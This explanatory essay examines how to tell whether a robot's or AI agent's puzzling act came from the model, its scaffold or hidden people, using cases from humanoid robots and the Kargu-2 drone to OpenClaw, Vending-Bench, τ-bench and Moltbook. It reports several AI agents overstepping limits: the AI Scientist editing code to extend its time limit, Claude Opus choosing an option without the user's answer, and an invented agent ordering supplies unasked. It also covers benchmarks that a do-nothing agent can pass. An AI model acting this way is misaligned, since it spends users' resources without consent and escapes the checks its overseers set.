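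If a lack of ground contact caused the thrashing in the May video, lifting the robot should have made it worse. But Boing Boing's *Humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025) reports that the robot stopped moving once a worker had pulled the crane back and left it hanging in the air. TechSpot describes the robot as walking forward while it flailed, which suggests that its feet were reaching the floor. Perhaps the controller was working against a rope that kept pulling the body off balance. Or perhaps the robot stopped for another reason, since heise online reports that one of the engineers switched it off.

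Conflicting commands are another possible explanation. According to the H1 manual, the robot's built-in motion program starts at power-on and keeps sending commands even if nobody touches the remote control. If developers run their own program without first putting the robot into a special mode, the two sets of commands can conflict and make it jitter. Jittering sounds milder than what the video shows, but this explanation is worth checking because the engineers were apparently running a test.

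Some kind of control failure is far more likely than an attack. A robot attacking the men would have aimed at them and adjusted as they moved away, and none of these reports describes that. The tether explanation is a reasonable guess that gained authority as more outlets repeated it.

Observers can attribute despair to a machine as easily as aggression. In June 2024, a robot that delivered documents for the city council in Gumi, South Korea, fell down a flight of stairs and broke. A witness had seen it circling in one spot beforehand. News outlets around the world reported a robot "suicide", and some blamed overwork.

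Circling can be an ordinary recovery routine. In the standard navigation package of ROS, a popular open-source toolkit for robots, a robot that can't find a path clears part of its map and turns on the spot to look for free space. If that fails, it clears more of the map and turns again. The news reports don't show whether the Gumi robot had a routine like this, or why it went over the edge. A sensor that missed the top step or an error in the map would explain the fall, and an engineer could check the robot's data for either.

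### People behind the machine

Sometimes a robot's behavior does reflect a choice, but a hidden person made it. At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests, and many viewers took them to be autonomous. Bloomberg later reported that the robots could walk without outside control but that remote staff had handled many of the interactions. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. The robots' walking that evening was therefore some evidence about Tesla's software, while their conversation reflected the work of its staff.

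A hidden operator can also produce strange behavior by accident. In a clip from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocks over water bottles, raises both hands to its head and falls backward. Many viewers thought a remote operator had taken off a headset without disconnecting first. This would explain the otherwise puzzling gesture, though the clip alone can't confirm it.

Filming choices can add to the confusion even when no one means to deceive. To make the robot look more natural on film, the H1 manual advises keeping its knees nearly straight and reducing stepping on the spot, which is one of the more visible signs of a balance controller at work.

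Some companies are open about remote control. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it said its staff could steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal, a person controlled every task. Owners will find it harder than the reporter did to tell when a person is in control, because the robot may fold one shirt by itself and the next with somebody's help.

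A single routine can also combine a fallback with remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up. Some of the cars that looked confused were waiting for a reply. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of these workers were in the Philippines and that they gave guidance but did not drive the cars. If that is right, a car that edges around an obstacle after a long pause may be following a person's suggestion while its own software does the steering.

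### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Observers of a drone strike may also have to judge whether a person or a machine chose to attack, with almost no access to either. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that during a 2020 offensive by forces of the Government of National Accord, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating enemy troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

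News outlets went further, as in the Live Science headline *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya with no human input*.

The Panel's wording supports a weaker claim. Because it uses "or", it does not specify which kind of weapon hit whom. Saying that the weapons were "programmed to attack" without a connection describes what they could do, but does not establish that they did it on any particular occasion. The passage gives no date, place or victim for a strike by a Kargu-2. The Panel lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media as sources for the whole section, but does not tie any of them to this claim.

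The Panel was investigating violations of an arms embargo, so it needed to show that Turkey had sent the drones to Libya. It did not need to establish how the drones selected their targets.

Experts disagreed about whether autonomous use of the Kargu-2 could be inferred. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces an analysis from the technology site The Verge in which Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, says autonomous use was "heavily" implied. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agrees that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but says "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also points out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so casualties are hard to attribute to any one weapon.

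Turkey denied the claim. EurAsian Times reports that the head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, insisted that an operator has to press a button. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official, Demir, as saying that the procedure for giving the final order was clear. Both had an interest in denying the claim, and STM promoted the drone's use of machine learning against vehicles and people in its marketing. The claim and the denials can both be true if an operator selects a target and the drone then tracks it without help.

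*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that it is impossible to say whether the drone attack in Libya was autonomous. If the drones only locked onto targets and followed them, they were more like heat-seeking missiles. From the ground, an autonomous drone looks like any other, and even taking one apart may not reveal everything it can do.

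The dispute is about how the targets were selected. People launched the drones and set their mission, so there is no need to suppose that a drone took the initiative. It is not known whether a person picked each target or only specified a kind of target for the software to find. In the second case, a drone that lost its signal could still strike, and the attack would be a lost-link behavior that somebody had approved in advance. The evidence from Libya is consistent with this but does not show that it happened.

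### Questions for the maker

Before judging a robot's act, an investigator should ask its maker:

- Which routines can move the machine without a new command, and which of them were running? The answer should cover balance control and anything that starts at power-on.
- What reading started the routine, and was it correct? At Cruise, the crucial reading was "side impact".
- Was the machine in a situation the routine was designed for? A hanging robot with its walking program on was not.
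- What else could the software have done at that moment, and what would have made it do so?
- Why did the act end? A slipping wheel, an engineer at the off switch and a completed maneuver can all look like a change of mind.
- Could anyone control the machine remotely or send it advice? If so, the maker should be able to say who was connected, when, and for which movements.
- For a weapon, did a person choose this particular target, and could anyone have called off the attack?
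- Which recorded data support the explanation, and has anyone outside the company examined them? Automated cars often carry recorders that can answer this, while the public evidence about the thrashing H1 is a short video.
- Has the maker changed the routine since? A recall like Cruise's shows which part the company itself held responsible.

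## Checking the software around a language model

Language-model agents are easier to investigate than robots in one way. Nearly everything exchanged between the model and its scaffold is text, and several popular scaffolds have public code and documentation, so an outsider can often find the rule that caused a puzzling action.

A model does nothing between calls. It receives text, writes a reply and stops. An agent seems to work continuously because its scaffold keeps calling the model in a loop, and one turn of that loop goes roughly like this:

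1. A person's message, a timer or the end of the previous turn wakes the agent.
2. The scaffold assembles the text that the model will receive. It may add stored notes and standing instructions, and it may cut older messages to save space.
3. The scaffold sends this text to a model, which isn't always the one the user picked.
4. The model writes a reply. This may include a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command or send an email.
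5. The scaffold looks for a tool call. If it finds one, it runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. If it doesn't, a preset rule determines whether it stops, asks again or substitutes an action.
6. The scaffold checks whether the model has signaled that it is finished and whether the run has reached a limit on steps, time or money. If not, the loop starts again.

The model only writes the reply, and the software around it runs the tools. A fault in either can look like a fault in the other. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a guide to supervising agents, advises checking both that the software ran the tools without error and that the model directed the right actions.

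### What wakes the agent

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, has a heartbeat feature that is on by default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the feature wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and sends the model a fixed prompt where a user's message would go. The prompt points to a checklist and tells the model to reply "HEARTBEAT_OK" if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards the reply if it starts or ends with that code and contains no more than 300 other characters. The chat history also hides the heartbeat prompts, although the underlying transcript can still contain them.

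A user therefore sees only the runs in which the model wrote a message. The default interval produces 48 heartbeats a day. If the model wrote for no good reason on one in 50 of them, the user would get about one odd message a day and never see the other 47 runs. The message might look like sudden curiosity or affection.

The timer doesn't fully explain such a message, because the model could have replied with the code instead. The sample checklist in OpenClaw's documentation includes "a lightweight check-in if nothing else is pending" during the day, so an agent that asks whether its owner needs anything may just be following the list. OpenClaw does not deliver heartbeat replies to outside channels by default, so if one appears on somebody's phone, the operator has probably changed that setting.

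The documentation's explanation of the default prompt quotes two phrases, about outstanding tasks and checking on "your human", that do not appear in the default prompt printed on the same page. They may be left over from an earlier version. The transcript of the run is a better guide than the documentation to what the model received.

An agent with a timer does not necessarily take initiative. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with OpenClaw agents that had email, chat and unrestricted access to their own virtual machines. The agents could have used heartbeats and scheduled tasks to pursue long projects by themselves, but they rarely did. They kept asking for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously.

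One of these agents had instructions to check its email and respond when appropriate, but nobody had specified when to stop, so it kept answering the same messages. Recipients could have mistaken this for stubbornness. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run before an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10, so an agent that missed a task in the first days was not necessarily neglecting it.

Agents like OpenAI's Dots act unprompted by design, so an unrequested message from one no longer suggests a bug. If such an agent sends one useful unrequested message a day and a bug causes another once a month, about 97% of its unrequested messages are intended. The bug is much harder to notice because nobody is surprised to hear from the agent. An observer has to look for signs of it in the message's content, such as a reference to a request that nobody made.

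### What the model can still read

The text that reaches the model differs from what the user typed. Shapira and colleagues explain that on every turn, OpenClaw adds files describing the agent's personality, instructions, tools and user. The agent can edit these files itself. If its manner changes overnight, an edited file may be the cause, and the investigator then needs to find out who edited it.

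Scaffolds can also remove text or stop the agent. Inspect is a model-testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that Inspect's standard agent stops by default when a conversation fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. This can look like giving up. An operator can instead turn on automatic truncation, which shortens the conversation by roughly 30%, but the agent will then seem forgetful.

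Another option, compaction, summarizes or trims older material in the model's input while the framework keeps the complete history. A careful investigator who reads the full log may find an instruction near the top and conclude that the agent disobeyed it, although it was no longer in the model's input.

Truncation can also be wrongly blamed for an agent's failures. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages, and the scaffold passed them only the most recent 30,000 tokens each time. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, but the memory limit clearly wasn't the main problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 simulated days after its memory had filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Agents with more memory did worse. Across nine models, the correlation between the day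 memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, though nine models are too few to rule out some effect.

### When the scaffold cannot use the reply

A model sometimes writes something that the scaffold can't interpret. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, then adds an error message to the conversation and continues. It does the same when a command takes too long. A user who sees only the eventual success may credit the model with determination. SWE-agent, the larger program that mini-swe-agent grew out of, removes all but the first of these error messages once a retry succeeds, so a model that later understates how many mistakes it made may no longer have a record of them.

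Retries can also make a model look more compliant than it is. Inspect has an optional setting, "retry_refusals", that repeats a request after a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time and the operator allows three retries. If the tries are independent, the model will comply within four tries in 59% of cases. An evaluator who sees only the final answers would think it complied more often than it refused.

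A refusal may not reflect the model's caution, because a separate filter may have blocked a reply that the model would have given. With the same setting, Inspect retries a request when the output is labeled "content_filter". According to Inspect's documentation, requests near the boundary of a filter may succeed on another try.

Inspect also lets an operator allow an agent more than one answer, although the default is one. If the operator allows three, the scaffold grades each answer and lets the model continue after a wrong one. Someone reading the transcript may think the model doubted itself and checked its work, when the scaffold had graded the answer against the key and prompted the model to try again.

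Parsing failures are harder to handle in games, which often can't continue until every player has moved. In the board game Diplomacy, a unit without a valid order holds its position, so a model whose orders the software can't read will seem defensive.

Social dilemmas have the same problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose a model plays 100 rounds, gives an unreadable reply in 20 of them, and cooperates in half of the other 80. If the scaffold counts unreadable replies as cooperation, the model's cooperation rate will be 60% rather than 50%. A second model with the same tendencies but 40 unreadable replies would score 70% and seem friendlier only because it is worse at following the format.

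Substituting a random move doesn't solve this. A model that defects in every readable round but gives unreadable replies in 20 others would appear to cooperate in about ten. A researcher might interpret these moves as forgiveness and look for what the other player had done to earn it. Reporting unreadable replies separately is safer.

### Automatic messages to continue

When a model's reply is readable but contains no tool call, Inspect's standard agent sends the model a message asking it to use its best judgment and proceed, or to submit its answer if it has finished. *Evaluation Harness*, part of the documentation for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, describes a simulated user that tells the agent to keep working and "NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP". The simulated user offers the agent a command for giving up only after repeated messages. If an agent never asks a question in such a test,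 that is poor evidence that it is overconfident.

The message in Vending-Bench was "Continue on your mission by using your tools." It offered no way to finish. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the model tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, decided the business had failed and declared it closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, Sonnet wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime.

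The scaffold then sent the continue message, and Sonnet answered that this was its final response and the business was dead. The scaffold kept sending the message, and Sonnet replied with mock crime records and then an announcement that the business was "METAPHYSICALLY IMPOSSIBLE". The scaffold was still sending it at message 1,075, almost 700 messages after Sonnet had said it was finished, and the last reply was blank.

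Sonnet repeatedly tried to stop, but automatic messages told it to continue. With those messages removed, the transcript would look like the work of an agent that could not let go of a grievance. The strange content and the email to the FBI still came from Sonnet, since nothing in the continue message suggested either.

A continue message can also make a model look resilient. At message 245 of one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and it could not go on. More than 700 messages later, it was writing pleas for something to do. It then began writing about itself in the third person, inferred from the date on an old email that its products had arrived, and made some sales. The model solved the problem, but a scaffold that stopped at the first reply without a tool call would have recorded a failure.

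The worst o3-mini run shows how a continue message can hide a parsing problem. The model wrote that it was advancing to the next day and named the right tool, but in an ordinary sentence instead of the required format. The scaffold found no tool call and sent the continue message. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. If the alternating pattern in the printed excerpt held throughout, around 650 of those were the scaffold's. The model's text shows it trying to take the same sensible step every time, though a chart of business activity would suggest it had lost interest. An explicit format error, like mini-swe-agent's, might have helped, but nobody tested this.

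These messages also cause trouble in commercial products. In a 2026 support thread, *Agent proceeds with option B without waiting for explicit user choice*, a user reports that the agent Rebel offered three options and asked which one to apply. Before the user could answer, the scaffold sent a message that the task appeared incomplete. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, replied "Perfect, proceeding with Option B" and made the change.

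A reply from the developer, written by his agent, confirms that the software had treated a pending question as unfinished work. The company fixed this by preventing the automatic message when a question is pending. The message triggered the episode, but Opus could have repeated the question instead of selecting Option B. Its choice is some evidence that it accepted a vague system message as permission.

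A bug in the coding tool Cursor made the cause of an agent's behavior even harder to see. A user reports in *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation* that about five seconds after finishing an answer, the agent would start working again with no new request. In its visible reasoning, the agent wrote that the user had mentioned an interruption. Cursor's staff confirmed that the software was wrongly adding hidden text about an interruption to finished conversations. The model had mistaken this text for the user's words, so a user who read its reasoning might have thought it was hallucinating.

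Asking the agent to explain itself may not help in these cases. *Synthetic Ownership* (rolibosch) describes a test in which a script inserted a line into a conversation as if the model had written it. When asked about a word in that line, the model said it had used the word "somewhat unreflectively". This is a single exchange, but it resembles ChatGPT's "Yes, I did!" to a user who asked whether it had written to them first.

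Some claims about autonomy also depend on follow-up prompts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said the model had improved games "autonomously over millions of tokens", but also that OpenAI had used preselected prompts such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game". The model did the programming, but these prompts kept it going, so the number of prompts matters when judging how autonomous it was.

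Models can be persistent even when the scaffold doesn't make them so. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which examines user complaints about GPT-5-Codex, found that the model retried tasks with longer and longer timeouts, and explains that OpenAI had designed it to be very persistent. Passi and Singh describe a more troubling case from 2024 with Sakana AI's research system, the AI Scientist. When its experiments exceeded the experimenters' time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

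### How runs end

A run can end because the model has finished or because the scaffold has stopped it. OpenHands has a "stuck detector" that is on by default and can halt a run. Its listed triggers include the same action producing the same result four times, the same action causing an error three times, and three messages in a row from the agent without progress. A user may think a halted agent gave up when it was about to try again. An agent waiting for a slow job could also trigger the detector by checking repeatedly and getting the same answer.

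The software can also stop an agent by limiting its steps or spending. OpenHands allows 500 iterations per run by default. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets the loop run until Claude finishes unless the operator sets a limit. The same model could therefore seem more persistent in one product than in another because the limits differ.

When a SWE-agent run exceeds its budget, the scaffold automatically submits whatever edits exist. Its designers set the budget at $4 per task in their experiments. A grader who receives a half-finished repair may conclude that the model was careless or falsely claimed to be done, although the model never submitted anything. The log should show whether the model or the budget limit triggered the submission.

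### A benchmark that rewarded doing nothing

Defaults in the grading can mislead observers as much as defaults in the agent. τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer service requests, such as changing a flight, while following company rules. It grades the agent by checking whether the database ends up in the correct state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for those the correct state is an unchanged database.

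Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent using GPT-4o. The empty-response agent passed only 6% of the same benchmark's retail tasks, so how often an agent can pass this way depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

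This makes it easy to mistake inaction for caution. If a scaffold crashed or couldn't read any of the model's tool calls, the database would stay unchanged, and the model would get credit for refusing every forbidden request.

Several capable models have scored below the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks with the same scaffold and reported 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, but 30% for GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, 20% for o3 and 16% for GPT-4.1. The models that scored below 38% weren't necessarily less useful than an agent that does nothing. An agent that completed 19 real changes but broke the rules on every forbidden request would also score 38% (19 of 50 tasks). Reporting the two kinds of task separately would distinguish the two agents.

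τ-bench remained in use after the audit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes its check of the database as capturing whether the agent understood the task and executed the correct actions. For the impossible requests, it captures neither unless the grader also looks at what the agent did.

Vending-Bench may have a similar weakness. Agents start with $500, and the simulated clock moves when they use a tool. If nothing else moves it, an agent that never used a tool would pay no fees and finish with $500. Four of the nine models averaged less than that, including GPT-4o at $335. Backlund and Petersson do not report a run with such an agent, so the $500 baseline is only a calculation from their rules. The lowest result in any Sonnet run was $476, so the Sonnet that declared its business dead finished with at least that much, which is more than any of those four models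 averaged.

### A different model behind the same name

On February 12, 2026, a programmer using OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become much slower since the morning and had a "very different feeling". The programmer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. The log entry appears in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News.

OpenAI had introduced this rerouting as a safety measure. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes flag legitimate work. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) counts dozens of such reports from users. Although the policy was public, many affected users could not see when it was applied to them, because only the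 latest test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice when OpenAI wrote its page. The other versions were due to add one within days.

Without the log, the programmer would have had good reason to think that GPT-5.3-Codex had got worse. But the log is conclusive only for that occasion. The programmer later claimed to be able to notice a switch quickly, which is weaker evidence because a model can seem slow or different for other reasons. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user found the model about three times slower than its predecessor, apparently on launch day, and wondered whether heavy traffic was the cause.

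Asking a model which one it is can fail too. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, users who had selected GPT-5.5 found GPT-5.4 mini in their usage records. One user asked the model for its knowledge cutoff and got June 2024. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same date, so the answer could not show which model was running. The cause is unconfirmed, but a scaffold might use a small model for side jobs, such as naming a conversation, without replacing the main one.

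Security checks are not the only reason for a switch:

- **Quotas.** Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, cites OpenAI documentation that gives ChatGPT Plus and Go users 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours. After that, ChatGPT switches to a smaller model. A user deep in a long task may think the model is getting tired or lazy.
- **Outages.** During a failure on July 20, 2026, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex and posted this on its status page. Someone who didn't check the page might have noticed only that the assistant's style had changed.
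- **Rescues.** OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, has an option that runs one turn on a stronger model when an agent is stuck in a loop, then switches back. This could look like a flash of insight.
- **Heartbeats.** OpenClaw lets an operator choose a separate model for heartbeat runs, so the agent that writes unprompted may not be the one that answers questions.

Even the right model can behave oddly because of the software that turns its output into text. In the same investigation of complaints about GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI found a subtle bug in its constrained sampling, which restricts the words a model can produce so that they fit a required format. The bug made the model produce sequences unlike those it had learned from. The model's name in the log would have been correct even though the bug had changed its behavior.

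### A transcript with each step labeled

This example is invented, but each default in it resembles one described above. An agent manages email for a bakery. One evening, the owner tells it to ask before ordering anything.

| Step | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaffold | A timer wakes the agent at 6:00 and sends a standing prompt to deal with anything urgent in the inbox. |
| 2 | Scaffold | To save space, it cuts the oldest messages from the model's input, including the owner's instruction. |
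| 3 | Model | It calls the tool that opens the inbox. |
| 4 | Scaffold | It runs the tool and returns an email from the flour supplier, who is ten bags short and offers a more expensive brand, a later delivery or a refund. |
| 5 | Model | It writes a message asking the owner which option to take. |
| 6 | Scaffold | It finds no tool call in the message and automatically tells the model to continue. |
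| 7 | Model | It chooses the expensive brand and writes an order for ten bags, but makes a formatting error. |
| 8 | Scaffold | It rejects the order and returns an error message. |
| 9 | Scaffold | It finds the usual model overloaded and sends the next request to a smaller one. |
| 10 | Model (substitute) | It fixes the format but orders 100 bags. |
| 11 | Scaffold | It sends the order to the supplier. |
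| 12 | Scaffold | It reaches the step limit, ends the run and notifies the owner that the task is complete. |

The owner wakes up to a notice about 100 bags of expensive flour. A timer started the run, truncation removed an instruction, and the scaffold wrote the notice. The number 100 came from a model the owner had never chosen. The log therefore supports very little of the impression that the agent started work on its own, ignored the instruction, spent recklessly and reported success.

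The software accounts for eight of the twelve steps, but it isn't to blame for everything. At step 7, the usual model tried to spend the owner's money without an answer to its own question, and only a formatting error stopped the order. This is the best evidence in the log of how the model behaves, and it is unfavorable. The evidence would be weaker if the scaffold gave the model no way to wait for a reply, which the investigator can check in the list of tools.

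Step 5 counts in the model's favor because the model tried to ask before ordering, even without the instruction. The owner never saw the question because this scaffold automatically sent the model a message to continue after any reply without a tool call.

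## Judging from outside, without access to the system

The bakery owner can open the log, but most people who encounter someone else's agent see only what it posts. Its prompts, timers and settings are on a stranger's computer. In early 2026 the public had to judge agents this way twice, first on a social network called Moltbook and then in a dispute over a piece of code. Both cases involved agents running on OpenClaw, the framework whose heartbeat wakes an agent at set intervals.

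### What people saw on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only. Within days, its accounts were discussing their own consciousness, announcing a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

Reasons for doubt appeared almost as quickly. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected, with about 1.5 million registered agents belonging to roughly 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about the site were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to reveal its owner's credit card details. But Platformer also thought bots had probably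 written much of the site, because there were so many posts.

An observer who saw one strange post therefore had several possible explanations. The model might have picked the topic after a heartbeat woke it, or its owner might have told it what to post. A person might also have bypassed the agent and written the post directly. Moltbook's instructions to agents also suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today".

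### Measuring how regularly an account posts

Li tried to separate these explanations by timing. An agent that posts when its heartbeat wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, whereas a person who prompts an agent at odd moments should make the gaps uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

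Suppose two accounts each post six times in 20 hours, so the five intervals between posts average four hours. The first account's intervals are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours. Their standard deviation is 0.63 hours, and dividing that by the average gives a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.16. The second account's intervals are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, with a standard deviation of 6 hours and a CoV of 1.5. Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

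Li's data cover Moltbook's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts had the five posts that the test requires. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes, and none clearly started with an autonomous agent. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but Li attributes that theme to people too, because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a security breach temporarily took the site offline. The fifth theme, the phrase "my human", appeared in Moltbook's own instructions. Li could not classify the sixth, claims about a secret language.

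The conclusion about anti-human posts is shaky. "My human" was about a quarter as common after the shutdown, and it fell more steeply than three of the themes that Li attributes to people. Li attributes this decline to a disruption of the site's automated suggestions. If such a disruption can make a theme rarer, we can't infer from a theme's decline that people were behind it.

The search for origins also used keywords as broad as "existence" and "obsolete". The supposed first post about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought its sophistication suggested careful human writing, but language models routinely produce posts like that.

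### What regular timing can't show

Regular intervals suggest that a timer started each run, as with a scheduled news summary, so Li's "autonomous" accounts may not have shown any initiative.

The test can even count against an agent that makes choices. Suppose a heartbeat wakes an agent every four hours, and each time the model independently decides whether to post, doing so with probability p. Its CoV will settle at √(1 − p). An agent that always posts scores 0, while one that posts half the time scores 0.71 and falls in the ambiguous group. To count as autonomous, the agent would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats.

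People can also produce posts at regular intervals. An owner can write an advertisement into an agent's instructions and let the timer publish it every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

Uneven intervals have many possible causes as well. The second account in the example could belong to an agent on an hourly timer whose owner closed the laptop overnight. Li also mentions hosting problems and personality settings that make an agent's activity vary. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study of agents running on Moltbook on a 20-minute schedule. When sessions hit technical limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. A timing test would correctly detect human involvement here, but the people had only restarted the software.

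Shapira and colleagues also found, in their two weeks with OpenClaw agents, that most of the acts that looked autonomous involved some human help, such as restarting a failed job or telling an agent to "check email". In such cases a person triggers the act, but the model chooses what to write.

Li expected other signs of human involvement to agree with the timing, but they didn't. Promotional language and similar markers had almost no association with it (0.04, where 1 is a perfect association), and neither did the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li concludes that each sign measures a different aspect of human influence. That's possible, but one would also expect this result if timing revealed little about human influence. Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against.

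### The shutdown

Li therefore relies mainly on a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline, for 44 hours according to Li, and reset every agent's login token, so a person had to reconnect each agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were running the irregular accounts.

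The paper is inconsistent in places. Li does not explain why the overall figure is 36.9% here when 54.8% of classifiable accounts were irregular. The early returners still stand out against the higher figure, though by less. Li also writes elsewhere that agents on heartbeats resumed posting before human operators did, the opposite of the result that is supposed to validate the test. The shutdown dates in the methods section are about 68 hours apart, but the February 1 start date in the introduction would make the gap 44 hours.

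A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself makes an account look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, would have 18 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44, which gives a CoV of about 1.5. Li removed intervals shorter than one second but does not mention removing the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, an old account that came back quickly would probably count as human-influenced even if it posted at perfectly regular intervals before and after the shutdown.

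An early return shows that an owner was paying attention, but not that a person wrote, or even suggested, any particular post. Attentive owners may well have prompted their agents more often, so Li's interpretation could still be right about many accounts.

### What later studies of Moltbook add

Very fast posting is better evidence of automation than regular timing is. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) examined an agent called Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which is faster than anyone can type. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) also treats bursts as a sign of automation in a marketplace where agents offer people paid tasks. One account there posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. But bursts separated by long pauses give an account a high CoV, so Li's test would tend to classify it as human-influenced.

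Both interpretations can be right about the same account. Li describes four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments collected up to February 5, nearly all of them posted that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Software must have posted the comments, but somebody almost certainly set it up to flood the site, so the choice between human and machine is a bad one for these accounts.

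*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) took a more promising approach by examining the agents' instructions. Moltbook told agents to download a checklist from its server at regular intervals and follow it, and the checklist was public. The study used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes, then compared behavior before and after them. Agents responded immediately to hard limits on posting, but they mostly ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. In March, posts per day fell by half after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat instructions.

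This is fairly strong evidence that the checklist caused a lot of what people saw, because the checklist was public and changed on known dates. But other things were changing on Moltbook too, and the comparison describes agents in general rather than the origin of any one post. An observer can still start by checking whether a behavior is on the checklist. For example, an agent that returns to its thread to answer a comment may seem friendly, but according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the checklist instructs every agent to do that at the start of each session.

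### Personality files

An outside observer also can't learn anything about an agent's personality file from timing. On OpenClaw, this file is called SOUL.md, and the scaffold adds its text to the model's input. It may contain instructions to be blunt, to love cryptocurrency or to distrust authority. These instructions don't start an act, but they make some acts much more likely than others. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that people who write such files determine what an agent believes and which topics it discusses, so a harmful post on Moltbook need not reflect any intent of the agent's own.

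Owners may influence their agents without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts with their owners' activity on Twitter, using 43 measures of topic, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This held even for agents with no public biography, which the researchers interpret as a sign that agents pick up their owners' traits through everyday use. They may be right, but an owner who left the public biography blank could still have written a detailed personality in SOUL.md, which is private.

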